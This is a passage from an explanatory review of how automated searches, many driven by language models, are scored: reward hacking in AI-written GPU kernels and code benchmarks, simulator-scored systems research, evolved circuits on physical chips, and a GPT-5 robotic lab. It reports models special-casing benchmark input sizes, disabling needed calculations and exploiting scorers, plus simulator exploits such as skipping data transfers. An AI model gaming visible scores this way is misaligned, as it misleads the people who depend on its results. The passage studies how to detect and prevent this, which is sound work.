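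By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench optimizations were reward hacking. The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The paper's abstract presents these two differences as rates of reward hacking. According to the paper, the gap grows because the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains, after which the search increasingly selects candidates that only improve the visible score.

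The definition is broad, however. It covers kernels that switch off calculations needed for training, which is a clear exploit, but it can also cover honest kernels whose benefit is too small to measure. If a kernel accounts for a share f of a program's running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program's speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If a kernel takes 2% of the total time and becomes 1.5 times faster, the overall speedup is 1.0067, a gain of 0.67%. A measurement error of 1% could make that look like a slowdown, and the study would then count a real improvement as a hack. Part of the rise between 10 and 100 steps also occurs because a task can't count as hacked until the search has found some visible gain. The 73.8% is best understood as the share of optimizations that failed to carry over to training. The share that exploited the scorer is probably smaller, though the study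 can't separate the two.

The researchers tried a remedy they call retrospection. The model periodically reviewed the search history and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If so, later prompts included a warning, but the visible score stayed the same.

| When the model reviewed the search | Reward hacking, KernelBench | Reward hacking, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
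| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the settings reduced reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points. But reviewing 15% of steps helped while reviewing 10% or 20% did not, for no obvious reason, so chance may partly explain the result. Reviewing each new best score worked best on KernelBench and worst on ALE-Bench, where the rate of reward hacking rose by more than 20 points. The warnings also did not change the incentive, because the search still kept whichever candidate had the highest visible score.

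*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which reprints the workshop paper, reports the same kind of gap in 30 larger programming tasks. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests but did much worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but more searching did not reliably close the gap.

The group had more success when it changed the agent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let one agent rewrite another agent's code and kept the versions with the best hidden scores. None of the tasks used for selection involved kernels. The team then tested the agents on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 32% for the final version, and 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

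With 38 combinations, these percentages correspond to 21, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is fairly strong evidence of an improvement, but 12 is only three fewer than the engineers' agent's 15. One of the changes was a reminder in every prompt that private tests would decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes had reduced the hacking.

### Tests closer to deployment

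The simplest step towards real use is to test a kernel on an input size that the search did not use. In Metal-Sci, a language model repeatedly improves a scientific kernel on an Apple M1 Pro chip. The score combines results from three input sizes. Gallego tests a fourth size once at the end, and the model never receives the results.

One task was the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies. GPT-5.5 made the kernel 2.95 times as fast on cubes of data with sides of 32, 64 and 128. On the hidden size, 256, the kernel was only 0.23 times as fast as the original. The model had written special routines for the three sizes in the search, and the code used a much slower method for any other size.

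Another task was to draw random samples from a probability distribution. Claude Opus 4.7's kernel achieved a speedup of 10.6× but gave wrong samples at the hidden size. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 made similar changes to the same kernel, and their versions worked at the hidden size, with speedups of 17.6× and 18.6×. All three kernels had passed every check in the search, so only the extra test at the hidden size revealed the error.

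In *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) went further and tested each kernel in the software that would use it. Their 31 tasks come from changes developers made to Triton kernels in PyTorch and in vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models. After checking a kernel with the project's own unit tests, they ran a complete language model with it and measured the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, the delay before its first word and the time for each further word. To succeed, a kernel had to preserve the model's accuracy and be no more than about 2% slower than the developers' version.

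Five language models passed all the unit tests in 43% of attempts but succeeded on the whole task in only 19%. Many of the failures did not involve reward hacking. For example, one kernel added numbers in a different order and rounded them at a different point. Each error was small enough for the kernel to pass its unit tests, but the errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated words until the language model using the kernel did worse on a set of maths problems. A stricter tolerance in the unit test would not have easily solved this, because the acceptable error depends on which model uses the kernel and for how long.

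*Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is one of two projects that have taken kernels from a search into working systems. It used OpenEvolve, an open-source program similar to AlphaEvolve, to evolve kernels for chips from Nvidia and the Chinese company MetaX. The researchers kept timing variation within 1% by warming up the chip, repeating the measurements, discarding outliers and replaying a fixed sequence of operations. Consistent timing matters more in an evolutionary search than in a single comparison, because a kernel that wins through a lucky measurement can become the parent of later candidates. The winner's curse remains a concern when the true differences between kernels are also around 1%.

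Kernel-Smith also checks that the new kernel really runs, because some candidates called PyTorch's own code and recorded a speedup of about 1×. Checking by hand, Du and colleagues found that some strong models made changes that passed every check but had little practical value, such as rewriting a simple addition. A timing rule can't easily exclude such changes, since they are correct and may even be slightly faster.

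SGLang and LMDeploy, another system for running language models, have accepted code from Kernel-Smith. Their maintainers provided a human check after the search. Acceptance is good evidence that the code fits into a real project and that somebody considers it worth maintaining, which a speedup on KernelBench can't show.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's system for generating kernels for its own data centres, which use several types of chip, including some that Meta designed. The system looks up hardware information in a knowledge base, because language models' training data does not cover Meta's private chips. It produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and hardware platform in the evaluation. On production workloads, the kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times faster, and development took hours instead of weeks.

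A range that wide leaves the typical gain unclear, and a speedup on a production workload may not have been measured in live use, since engineers can run the same workload on a test machine. But Meta has a strong reason to catch false speedups, because in its data centres they would show up in its own computing costs instead of only misleading readers, as they would in a benchmark entry.

### Whether realistic scores prevent reward hacking

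Scoring a kernel within a complete system rules out several exploits. Huang and colleagues use a separate program, which the kernel can't alter, to measure the delay until the response arrives, so work in a background process still counts. Stored answers soon cause visible errors because the inputs keep changing and the rest of the language model uses each output immediately.

This is a good argument, but so far it rests mainly on the design. The Weco AI study used training speed only as a hidden test. It showed that a realistic score can expose gains that don't carry over, but it didn't test what would happen if a search optimized that score for 100 steps, with time to find its weaknesses.

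GSO is a benchmark in which models speed up real software projects. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests missed, even though the performance tests covered varied workloads. GSO now also checks submissions against written criteria for what counts as a hack. Using real code makes some exploits harder, but a model can still specialize its code to any fixed set of workloads.

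Realistic scores also take longer to measure for each candidate. SOL-ExecBench runs a kernel 180 times for each input, including warm-up runs, and a typical problem has 16 inputs. That makes 2,880 runs, or about three seconds for a kernel that takes one millisecond, plus the time to clear the cache and copy the inputs. In Metal-Sci, scoring took seconds, while the language models took between 0.6 and 6.6 minutes to write each candidate. A search like this could use many more test sizes and repeated timings without taking much longer overall.

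Testing a kernel inside a complete system is much slower. The evaluator has to start the software, load a language model, have it answer benchmark questions and then measure its speed, which probably takes minutes at best. The benefit of one kernel is also harder to detect among everything else the system does. Huang and colleagues found that their end-to-end timings varied by about 1% between runs, so an operator would need about 18 runs each of the old and new versions to measure the 0.67% gain in the earlier example at two standard errors from zero.

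The practical compromise is an evaluation cascade like AlphaEvolve's. The operator times every candidate kernel on its own, tests the best few on unseen sizes, and runs only the finalists in the complete system. The results from the complete system have to stay out of the search. If the operator keeps sending back rejected kernels with those results, the search will start to optimize for them, and the operator will need a new held-out test.

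## Computer systems research scored in simulators

A rule for scheduling cloud jobs may have to run for days before anyone can tell whether it saves money, whereas a kernel finishes in milliseconds. Researchers in computer systems, the field that covers networks, databases and data centres, therefore test many of their ideas in simulators. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, used such simulators to score candidates in generate-and-test loops. They tried 11 problems, mostly with OpenEvolve. Their loop closely resembles AlphaEvolve's, except that a researcher can watch the search and add hints.

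Cheng and colleagues argue that systems research suits this method because performance is easy to verify. The evaluator runs a system on typical workloads and compares the result with a baseline. Correctness is often easy to check too, since a program can confirm that a load balancer has assigned every task. The code that needs to change is usually short. But in most case studies the evaluator ran a simulator, so it verified performance only in simulation.

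### Cheap machines and fixed deadlines

Cloud providers sell spare capacity as spot instances, which cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary "on-demand" machines. The provider can take a spot instance back at any moment, and the job then needs time to restart elsewhere. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), who worked on this case study, give the example of a job that needs 40 hours of computing and is due in 60 hours. At each moment the scheduler can wait, use a spot instance if one is available, or use an on-demand machine.

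The human baseline was Uniform Progress, a rule from an award-winning 2024 paper. It spreads the work evenly, so this job should have completed 20 hours of computing after 30 hours. A job that has fallen behind must run at once, on a spot instance if possible and otherwise on demand. It then accepts every spot instance, even short-lived ones that waste money on start-up. If start-up takes 10 minutes and the provider takes the machine back after 15, the user pays for 15 minutes and gets 5 minutes of work.

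The simulator from the 2024 paper scored each candidate by replaying records of when spot instances were available. A candidate had to meet every deadline, and its score was the average cost saving. The search used 30% of the records. The final results cover the full set, which apparently includes that 30%, so they are not a pure held-out test.

OpenEvolve ran for 400 iterations, which took five hours and cost less than $20. The best rule tracks recent availability and, while there is time to spare, skips spot instances that look unstable. Its average cost savings were 7% higher than those of Uniform Progress, and up to 16.7% higher on individual records.

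*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, December 2025), an extension by the same group, shows how much this result depends on the search. The group ran three frameworks with two language models, repeating each search three times with a limit of 100 iterations. On the study's cost scale, where lower is better, Uniform Progress scored 101.7. The evolved rules had these averages:

| Framework | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 |
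|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 112.7 | 107.4 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 107.2 | 105.0 |
| GEPA | 99.1 | 95.7 |

Only GEPA, which uses written feedback to revise its candidates, beat the human rule, Uniform Progress, by up to 6%. OpenEvolve's rules cost 6% to 11% more than that baseline. The shorter searches may partly explain the results, because the best October candidate appeared at iteration 389. Even so, one successful search is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

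The group also tried scheduling across several cloud regions, for which nobody had published a rule. Their baseline was their own extension of Uniform Progress, which tries other regions in turn when the local one has no spot capacity. Figures for the average saving range from 26% to 48% in the October paper and from 17% to 35% in the December paper. Averaging the December results over repeated searches gives 12% to 14%. All three frameworks beat this baseline, but it was probably easier to beat than a published method.

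### Expert placement

A mixture-of-experts language model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. GPUs that hold popular experts become overloaded while others sit idle. A load balancer therefore copies the popular experts and reassigns experts to GPUs as demand changes.

The study measured balance with a balance factor, the average load per GPU divided by the highest load, which is 1 when the load is perfectly even. If four GPUs process 100, 80, 60 and 40 units of text, the average is 70 and the balance factor is 0.7. The balancer also has to be fast, or it becomes a bottleneck.

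The search started from open-source code by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. This code sorts experts by load and puts each one on the least loaded GPU with room. It achieved a balance factor of 0.66 in 540 milliseconds. The stronger human baseline, private code from a leading AI laboratory, achieved the same balance factor in 19.6 milliseconds.

OpenEvolve found a method that took 3.7 milliseconds, again with the same balance. It assigns sorted experts in a zigzag, or "snake", pattern. With eight experts whose loads run from 8 down to 1, the first four go to GPUs 1 to 4 and the next four go to GPUs 4 to 1, so every GPU has a load of 9. The code can calculate all these positions at once instead of looping through the experts. The search ran for 300 iterations, took about five hours and cost less than $10. In the December study, ShinkaEvolve reduced the time to 1.51 milliseconds, which was 13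 times faster than the private code.

The score gave equal weight to balance and speed. A 168-line simulator calculated balance from text in two public datasets, while the group measured speed by running the balancer. The speed depended on the hardware, and the group had to isolate the experiments so that other programs would not disturb the timing.

The fivefold speedup applies to the balancer, not to the language model that uses it. In a Hacker News discussion started by melissapan, a developer on the project said that DeepSeek's balancer had taken nearly half the time of each rearrangement in vLLM. Moving the experts' weights between GPUs took the rest. Even an instant balancer could therefore only cut rearrangement time by about half, and the effect on overall speed also depends on how often the system rearranges experts.

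The discussion also raised doubts about whether the idea was new. The private baseline already used the snake pattern, and Cheng and colleagues thought the language models were unlikely to have seen that code. But a commenter pointed to a 2024 paper that had used a snake pattern for load balancing, and the developer agreed that the core idea was similar. This doesn't affect the speedup, but it makes the case weaker evidence that the search can discover new algorithms.

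### Why researchers search in simulators

Running real systems is often too slow for scoring hundreds of candidates. Cheng, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Research for Databases*, give the example of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. To test a new rule for managing its memory cache, the evaluator would need 3 minutes to compile the code, 30 to load the data and 30 to run the queries. At 63 minutes each, 400 candidates would take more than 17 days. The full code of a real system may also be too long to fit in a language model's prompt.

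Cost matters more for spot scheduling. Li and colleagues estimate that a two-day job costs about $4,000 with on-demand machines. Even at a 90% discount, running the job once for each of 400 candidates would cost about $160,000, compared with less than $20 for the simulated search.

A simulator can also give every candidate the same conditions, which a real cloud market cannot. *SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a new scheduler on Amazon's cloud and had to launch it and its competitors at the same time so that they faced the same interruptions. Finally, failures in a simulator are harmless. In the multi-region search, several early candidates cut costs so aggressively that they missed deadlines, which would have delayed someone's work on real machines.

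### What a simulator leaves out

The SkyNomad study shows what a simple spot simulator can miss. Uniform Progress assumes one region with uniform prices, but real prices for the same machine varied by a factor of up to five between regions and up to 1.7 within 12 days. Moving a job with 500 gigabytes of saved data cost about $10 from the United States to Europe and $40 from Asia to the United States. The only way for a scheduler to check whether a region has spot capacity is to try to launch a machine there. The multi-region simulator in *Barbarians at the Gate* did include migration costs.

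Other simulators simplify different things. In another of the group's case studies, on transaction scheduling, the simulator assumes that every database operation takes the same time. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists published simulators that leave out network congestion, the gradual start of internet connections or the time storage takes to respond.

An omission in a simulator can change which candidate wins only if it affects the candidates unequally. Suppose a simulator ignores a $10 transfer fee and estimates that policy A costs $100 and policy B costs $110. If both policies move the job twice, each costs $20 more than estimated, and A is still cheaper. If only A moves the job twice, A costs $120 and B is cheaper. A search makes the second case more likely because it favors policies whose costs the simulator underestimates.

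Hwang and colleagues tested whether language models can tell when a flawed simulator recommends the wrong design. They altered one calculation in a simulator of language-model serving and built 29 pairs of problems. The altered simulator still recommended the right design for one problem in each pair, but a wrong one for the other. A model that always followed the recommendation would score 50%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly as well as they did with the unaltered simulator, but GPT-6 Sol scored only 66% and Grok 4.7 scored 67%.

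In a further test of two models, both did better when given only the simulator's code and settings than when they also saw its predictions or execution records. This suggests that a search agent should examine how the simulator works as well as read its scores. However, the right answers came from the unaltered simulator, so the study didn't test whether models can spot differences between a simulator and real machines.

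### Designing the evaluator and choosing the problem

Cheng and colleagues recommend varied workloads and separate validation sets to prevent overfitting. Spot schedulers they evolved on only 3% of the training records did worse on unseen availability patterns than schedulers evolved on all the records. The December study also recommends penalizing long programs, which discourages code that memorizes particular cases.

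The amount of feedback also affects the results. Spot schedulers reduced costs by 7.7% when the language model received only the average result, and by 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases. The reduction fell to 10.2% when it received a detailed breakdown of every record, a drop the group attributes to overfitting.

Simulators are as open to reward hacking as GPU benchmarks. One expert-placement candidate achieved excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight, so the group added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy. In a search for cheaper data transfers between clouds, a candidate cut costs 90% by not sending some of the data. These exploits were more common when the language model could rewrite a whole file. The December study therefore advises starting with small edits to marked sections, which prevents the model from changing the constraints.

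A single score also forces the operator to set a price on each goal. Another case study reordered database tables so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. The October score was

$$0.5h + \frac{0.5}{1+t}$$

where h is the share of text the model could reuse and t is the reordering time. Cutting t from 3 seconds to 1 would raise this score as much as increasing h by 25 percentage points. The December version used weights of 0.95 and 0.05, which reduced the equivalent gain in h to 1.3 points. A search with the first formula could sacrifice a lot of reuse for a small saving in time.

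Cheng and colleagues advise choosing problems where the change affects a small part of the system, the evaluator can reliably tell which candidate is better, and each test uses few resources. Schedulers and cache rules usually qualify, but protocols that involve many interacting machines do not, because the language model would have to coordinate changes across a lot of code. The group also excludes problems that existing mathematical solvers can handle directly. For suitable problems, it recommends testing candidates in stages, first with a rough cost model, then in more detailed simulators, and finally on the real system.

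### Results on real systems

There is little published evidence on that last step. Google's fleet measurements confirmed the simulator's results for Borg, but the Berkeley group has not published a comparable test of its evolved spot schedulers on a real cloud.

The SkyNomad experiments come closest. They cost about $8,000, and the new scheduler cut costs by a factor of 1.25 to 3.96 compared with existing systems. But researchers designed this scheduler by hand, and the experiments on Amazon's cloud did not compare it with the evolved multi-region policy. They show that a group can afford to test a few finalists, but they don't confirm the evolved policy's savings.

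Expert placement got further, and *Automating Algorithm Discovery* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues) announced that the team would add the evolved balancer to vLLM. The developer in the Hacker News discussion reported that, after further work on moving the weights, the overhead of rearranging experts had become "almost negligible", but gave no figure for the speed of the whole system. It is also unclear whether users received the evolved version. Code in vLLM's documentation still assigns experts in a loop that updates each group's load, much like DeepSeek's original method.

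The database study used a second loop to revise its simulator of PostgreSQL's cache, guided by the real performance of several known policies. The search then found a policy that had a 19.8% higher hit rate (the share of data requests served from memory) than the best existing method and moved 11.4% less data to and from storage. Testing the simulator against known policies is sensible, but its results may still be wrong for a new policy that works differently. For rewriting database queries, the search could use the real database, and the resulting policy cut response times by a factor of up to 6.8.

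Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Glia* that a decade of earlier research on designing systems with machine learning produced hundreds of papers but few deployments, partly because many policies were hard to understand and failed outside their training conditions. Some were trained in simulators that lacked important features of real networks. Engineers can inspect evolved code more easily than a neural network, so they are more likely to notice when a rule depends on behavior that occurs only in the simulator.

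## Circuits evolved on physical chips

Two older experiments, from the 1990s and 2002, used random mutation to search for electronic circuits and scored every candidate by physical measurement. Both found circuits that relied on effects nobody had planned to use. By contrast, an evolved scheduling rule is ordinary code, so stray electrical effects inside the machine that runs it hardly matter.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

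Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, worked with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small cells. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell computes and which neighbours it exchanges signals with, so loading new bits turns the chip into a different circuit.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed no clock or external timing components, either of which would have made the task trivial. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

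The search used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit, and the search started with 50 random strings. In each generation, it kept the best string unchanged and replaced the other 49 by combining pairs of higher-ranked strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

To score a candidate, the equipment loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency. An integrator, which adds up voltage over time, gave a reading i_t for each tone t. The score was

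$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where S₁ is the set of 1 kHz tones and S₁₀ the set of 10 kHz tones. A circuit scored well if its average voltage differed between the tones, whichever was higher.

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the difference was essential. With equal constants, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output got a positive score, because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The search then got stuck on such circuits. Thompson chose the constants so that these circuits would score zero. The score also had to vary by degree. Earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold for a logical 1, had failed.

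The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best one basically copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. At five seconds each, the 250,000 tests took about two weeks, most of the experiment's two to three weeks.

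### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then looked for the cells that the final circuit needed. A program picked cells at random, fixed their outputs at 0 or 1, and undid the change if performance fell. Some effects were too small for the automatic test to detect, so Thompson also watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. This left 32 cells.

Several of these cells had no connected path to the output. Fixing one in the top-left corner caused occasional stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another, in the bottom right, severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used the result it computed. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

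The circuit also worked for tones that the search had not used. Its output was steady at 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. But these limits shifted with temperature. During the search the chip had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone became unsteady. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on the speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

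Thompson also moved the final population to another 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the search had recovered perfect performance. *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, reports that the design did not transfer to other chips of the same model either.

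### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell built a circuit board on which a computer could connect plug-in components through programmable switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes searches on this board for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular alternating signal. The target frequency was 25 kHz, and the board held ten transistors but none of the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing.

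The score used the output's amplitude a and frequency f, averaged over 20 readings taken within about 2 milliseconds:

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz}\\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz}\end{cases}$$

Here k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, so f_min/f_max is 1 when the frequency is constant. A steady 25 kHz signal receives the full frequency reward, 25,000k. A 20 kHz signal with a ratio of 0.9 receives 18,000k, or 72% of it.

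Two features of this formula let a radio receiver score well. First, the amplitude term rewarded any strong output, including noise, so it favoured amplifiers. Layzell had added it because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, and earlier searches that rewarded only oscillation had found nothing to improve on. Second, the frequency term rewarded a steady signal whatever its source. Some circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. The copper tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that a receiver needs.

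These signals were steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of measurement to score well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and that their frequency fluctuated rapidly. The formula excluded one outside signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, by giving no frequency reward below 60 Hz, but nobody had thought to exclude radio waves.

Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. But evolved oscillators on this board could depend on the particular transistors used and on their surroundings. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. Some circuits stopped oscillating when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. They worked again after reloading, with the iron on or off, but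 only if the computer set the switches in the original order. The circuits probably needed an electric charge that this sequence left behind. In earlier experiments, circuits had stopped working without the oscilloscope used to observe them, because it had given current a path to ground.

Another group's oscillators, described in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), met their target because of how they were measured. They ran at a harmonic, or multiple, of the target frequency, and the sampling made them appear slower, an effect called aliasing. For example, a 3 kHz wave sampled 4,000 times a second can give the same readings as a 1 kHz wave. Bird and Layzell avoided this problem by passing the output through a frequency-to-voltage converter before the computer sampled it.

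### Why physical tests allow unexpected designs

A simulator contains only the effects its programmer wrote in. In a physical test, any effect that changes the measurement can raise the score, and the search will keep a circuit that uses it even if nobody knows the effect exists. Bird and Layzell conclude that simulated evolution can't invent a new kind of sensor, because a programmer has to specify in advance which signals can reach the circuit and how they affect it.

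Their own simulations support this argument. When they simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions did not oscillate. However, a simulation of a circuit that needed the oscilloscope worked once they added a resistor to represent the instrument. A simulator can therefore include a strange effect only after somebody has identified it, so it can't help a search find new ones.

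Bird and Layzell consider physical measurement necessary, but they also require components that have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of influence. A kernel on a graphics processor meets the first condition but hardly meets the other two, because the chip's designers designed its transistors to behave as clean switches. Heat can change how long the kernel takes but shouldn't change its answer, and the known timing exploits use software loopholes. A search over kernels is therefore much less likely to find something like Thompson's unconnected cells.

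For circuits, this freedom can lead to very compact designs. Human designers can't calculate every electrical interaction on a chip, so they divide a circuit into modules, limit how these affect each other and usually add a clock. Thompson's search had no such rules, and the circuit it produced contained many feedback loops that conventional design would forbid. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task, but he acknowledged that a genius might prove him wrong, and he did not build a conventional circuit for comparison. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) concluded that evolution can reach designs outside the scope of conventional methods, but called it only a good working hypothesis that such designs would be better in practice.

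The compact design also made the circuit harder to understand. Bird and Layzell could say only that its timing relied on a subtle analogue property, "possibly parasitic capacitance" (unintended storage of charge between parts of the chip). Without knowing what the circuit depends on, engineers can't easily predict when it will fail.

### Attempts to make circuits more robust

To fix this, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, with different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He later tried this with five chips, starting from the final population of the tone experiment. He kept the chips at the limits of the conditions the circuit was meant to work in, including temperature, power supply and electrical load. Gordon and Bentley report that a level of robustness evolved in four of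 five cases.

That is encouraging, though five cases are too few for a reliable success rate. The method also brings back part of the problem with simulators, because somebody has to choose which conditions to vary. A test with ten chips and ten temperatures would still miss a circuit's dependence on a soldering iron if the iron stayed on throughout.

Varied tests do not always produce general solutions. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's result with attempts to evolve circuits that multiply three-bit numbers. Those searches scored circuits on only some of the possible inputs and never found a fully general multiplier, even when they drew a new random sample every generation. Generalizing across temperatures is probably easier because the effects of temperature are fairly gradual, so a circuit that works at both extremes will usually work in between. Success on one multiplication, such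 as 3 × 5, is much weaker evidence that a circuit will succeed on another, such as 6 × 7.

Stoica and colleagues had evolved transistor circuits that worked on the chip but sometimes failed in simulation, so they scored some members of each generation on hardware and others in software. This favours designs that work in both, but it also discourages designs that rely on effects missing from the simulator. Keymeulen and colleagues evolved robot controllers in as many simulated environments as possible. Gordon and Bentley describe both methods but give no figures for how well they worked. Researchers have also added random noise and faulty gates to simulators, which makes it harder for a circuit to depend on an exact voltage or delay that would differ on a real chip.

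A stricter approach is to forbid designs that could use such effects. Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory banned feedback loops from some of its evolved circuits so that they would behave the same on a chip as in simulation, a rule that would have excluded Thompson's circuit.

Dependence on one chip can also be useful if the search runs separately on every unit. Gordon and Bentley describe mobile phone filters whose components varied slightly because of manufacturing. A separate search adjusted each filter for its own variations, so the solutions did not have to transfer between filters. The adjustments allowed the manufacturer to use cheaper components and discard fewer finished filters.

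### Experiments on modern chips

Xilinx discontinued Thompson's chip soon after these experiments. Manufacturers stopped documenting their chips' configuration bits and began encrypting them, so researchers could no longer mutate circuits directly. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame this for the long halt in research. Other accounts attribute it more to slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Both explanations are plausible, since a new chip would not have shortened a two-week search.

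Whitley and colleagues could resume the work because hobbyists had deciphered the configuration format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. They first loaded the same simple, hand-designed oscillator onto four chips and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

The team then evolved an oscillator on one chip. Its score depended on how close the number of pulses in one second came to a target, which does not show whether the pulses are evenly spaced. The best circuit met the target during the search, but its pulses were irregular, and later counts differed from the target by as much as 100. On two other chips, this circuit produced no measurable output. On a third, it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. The circuit worked normally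 again when the chip cooled.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's tone experiment on an iCE40 and produced a working discriminator. Its system could load more than 130 times as many circuits per second as previous approaches. Whitley and colleagues had needed about 3.5 seconds to load each circuit, so loading alone would have taken ten days for 250,000 candidates.

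More recent research applies the method to reservoir computing, in which a fixed network transforms an input signal and training adjusts only the weights that read the network's outputs. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) also evolves what each node of the network computes and scores the resulting networks on a low-cost FPGA board. Software can change a node's function without compiling a new configuration for the chip, and the project aimed to complete each search in hours to days.

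## Automated laboratories that score candidates by experiment

Testing a chemical recipe can take a day and uses up the ingredients, whereas Thompson's equipment tested a circuit in five seconds and reused the chip. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out such experiments and software chooses the next ones from the results. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the software commonly uses evolutionary search or statistical methods such as Bayesian optimization, which fits a model to the results so far and picks the experiments that look most useful. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes four programs that designed enzymes for robots to test, all of which quickly found heat-stable enzymes.

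Language models can now propose the experiments too. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedical tests, which are slow, expensive and only partly informative, with program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money.

### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Laboratory staff break open bacteria and keep the lysate, an extract that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They mix it with DNA that encodes the protein they want, plus amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to work out by reasoning alone.

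OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston to look for cheaper recipes. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe six rounds of experiments over six months. The test protein was a green fluorescent one, whose brightness shows how much of it a reaction has produced. Each round had the same basic steps:

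1. **Propose.** GPT-5 designs plates of 384 small wells, with 78 recipes on each plate.
2. **Check.** Software rejects any design that the laboratory can't carry out.
3. **Mix.** Robots make each recipe in four separate wells, at 20 microlitres per well.
4. **Incubate.** The plates usually stay at 30°C for 20 hours.
5. **Measure.** An instrument reads the brightness of each well, and software converts it into grams of protein per litre.
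6. **Return.** GPT-5 receives the results, writes a notebook entry about them and designs the next plates.

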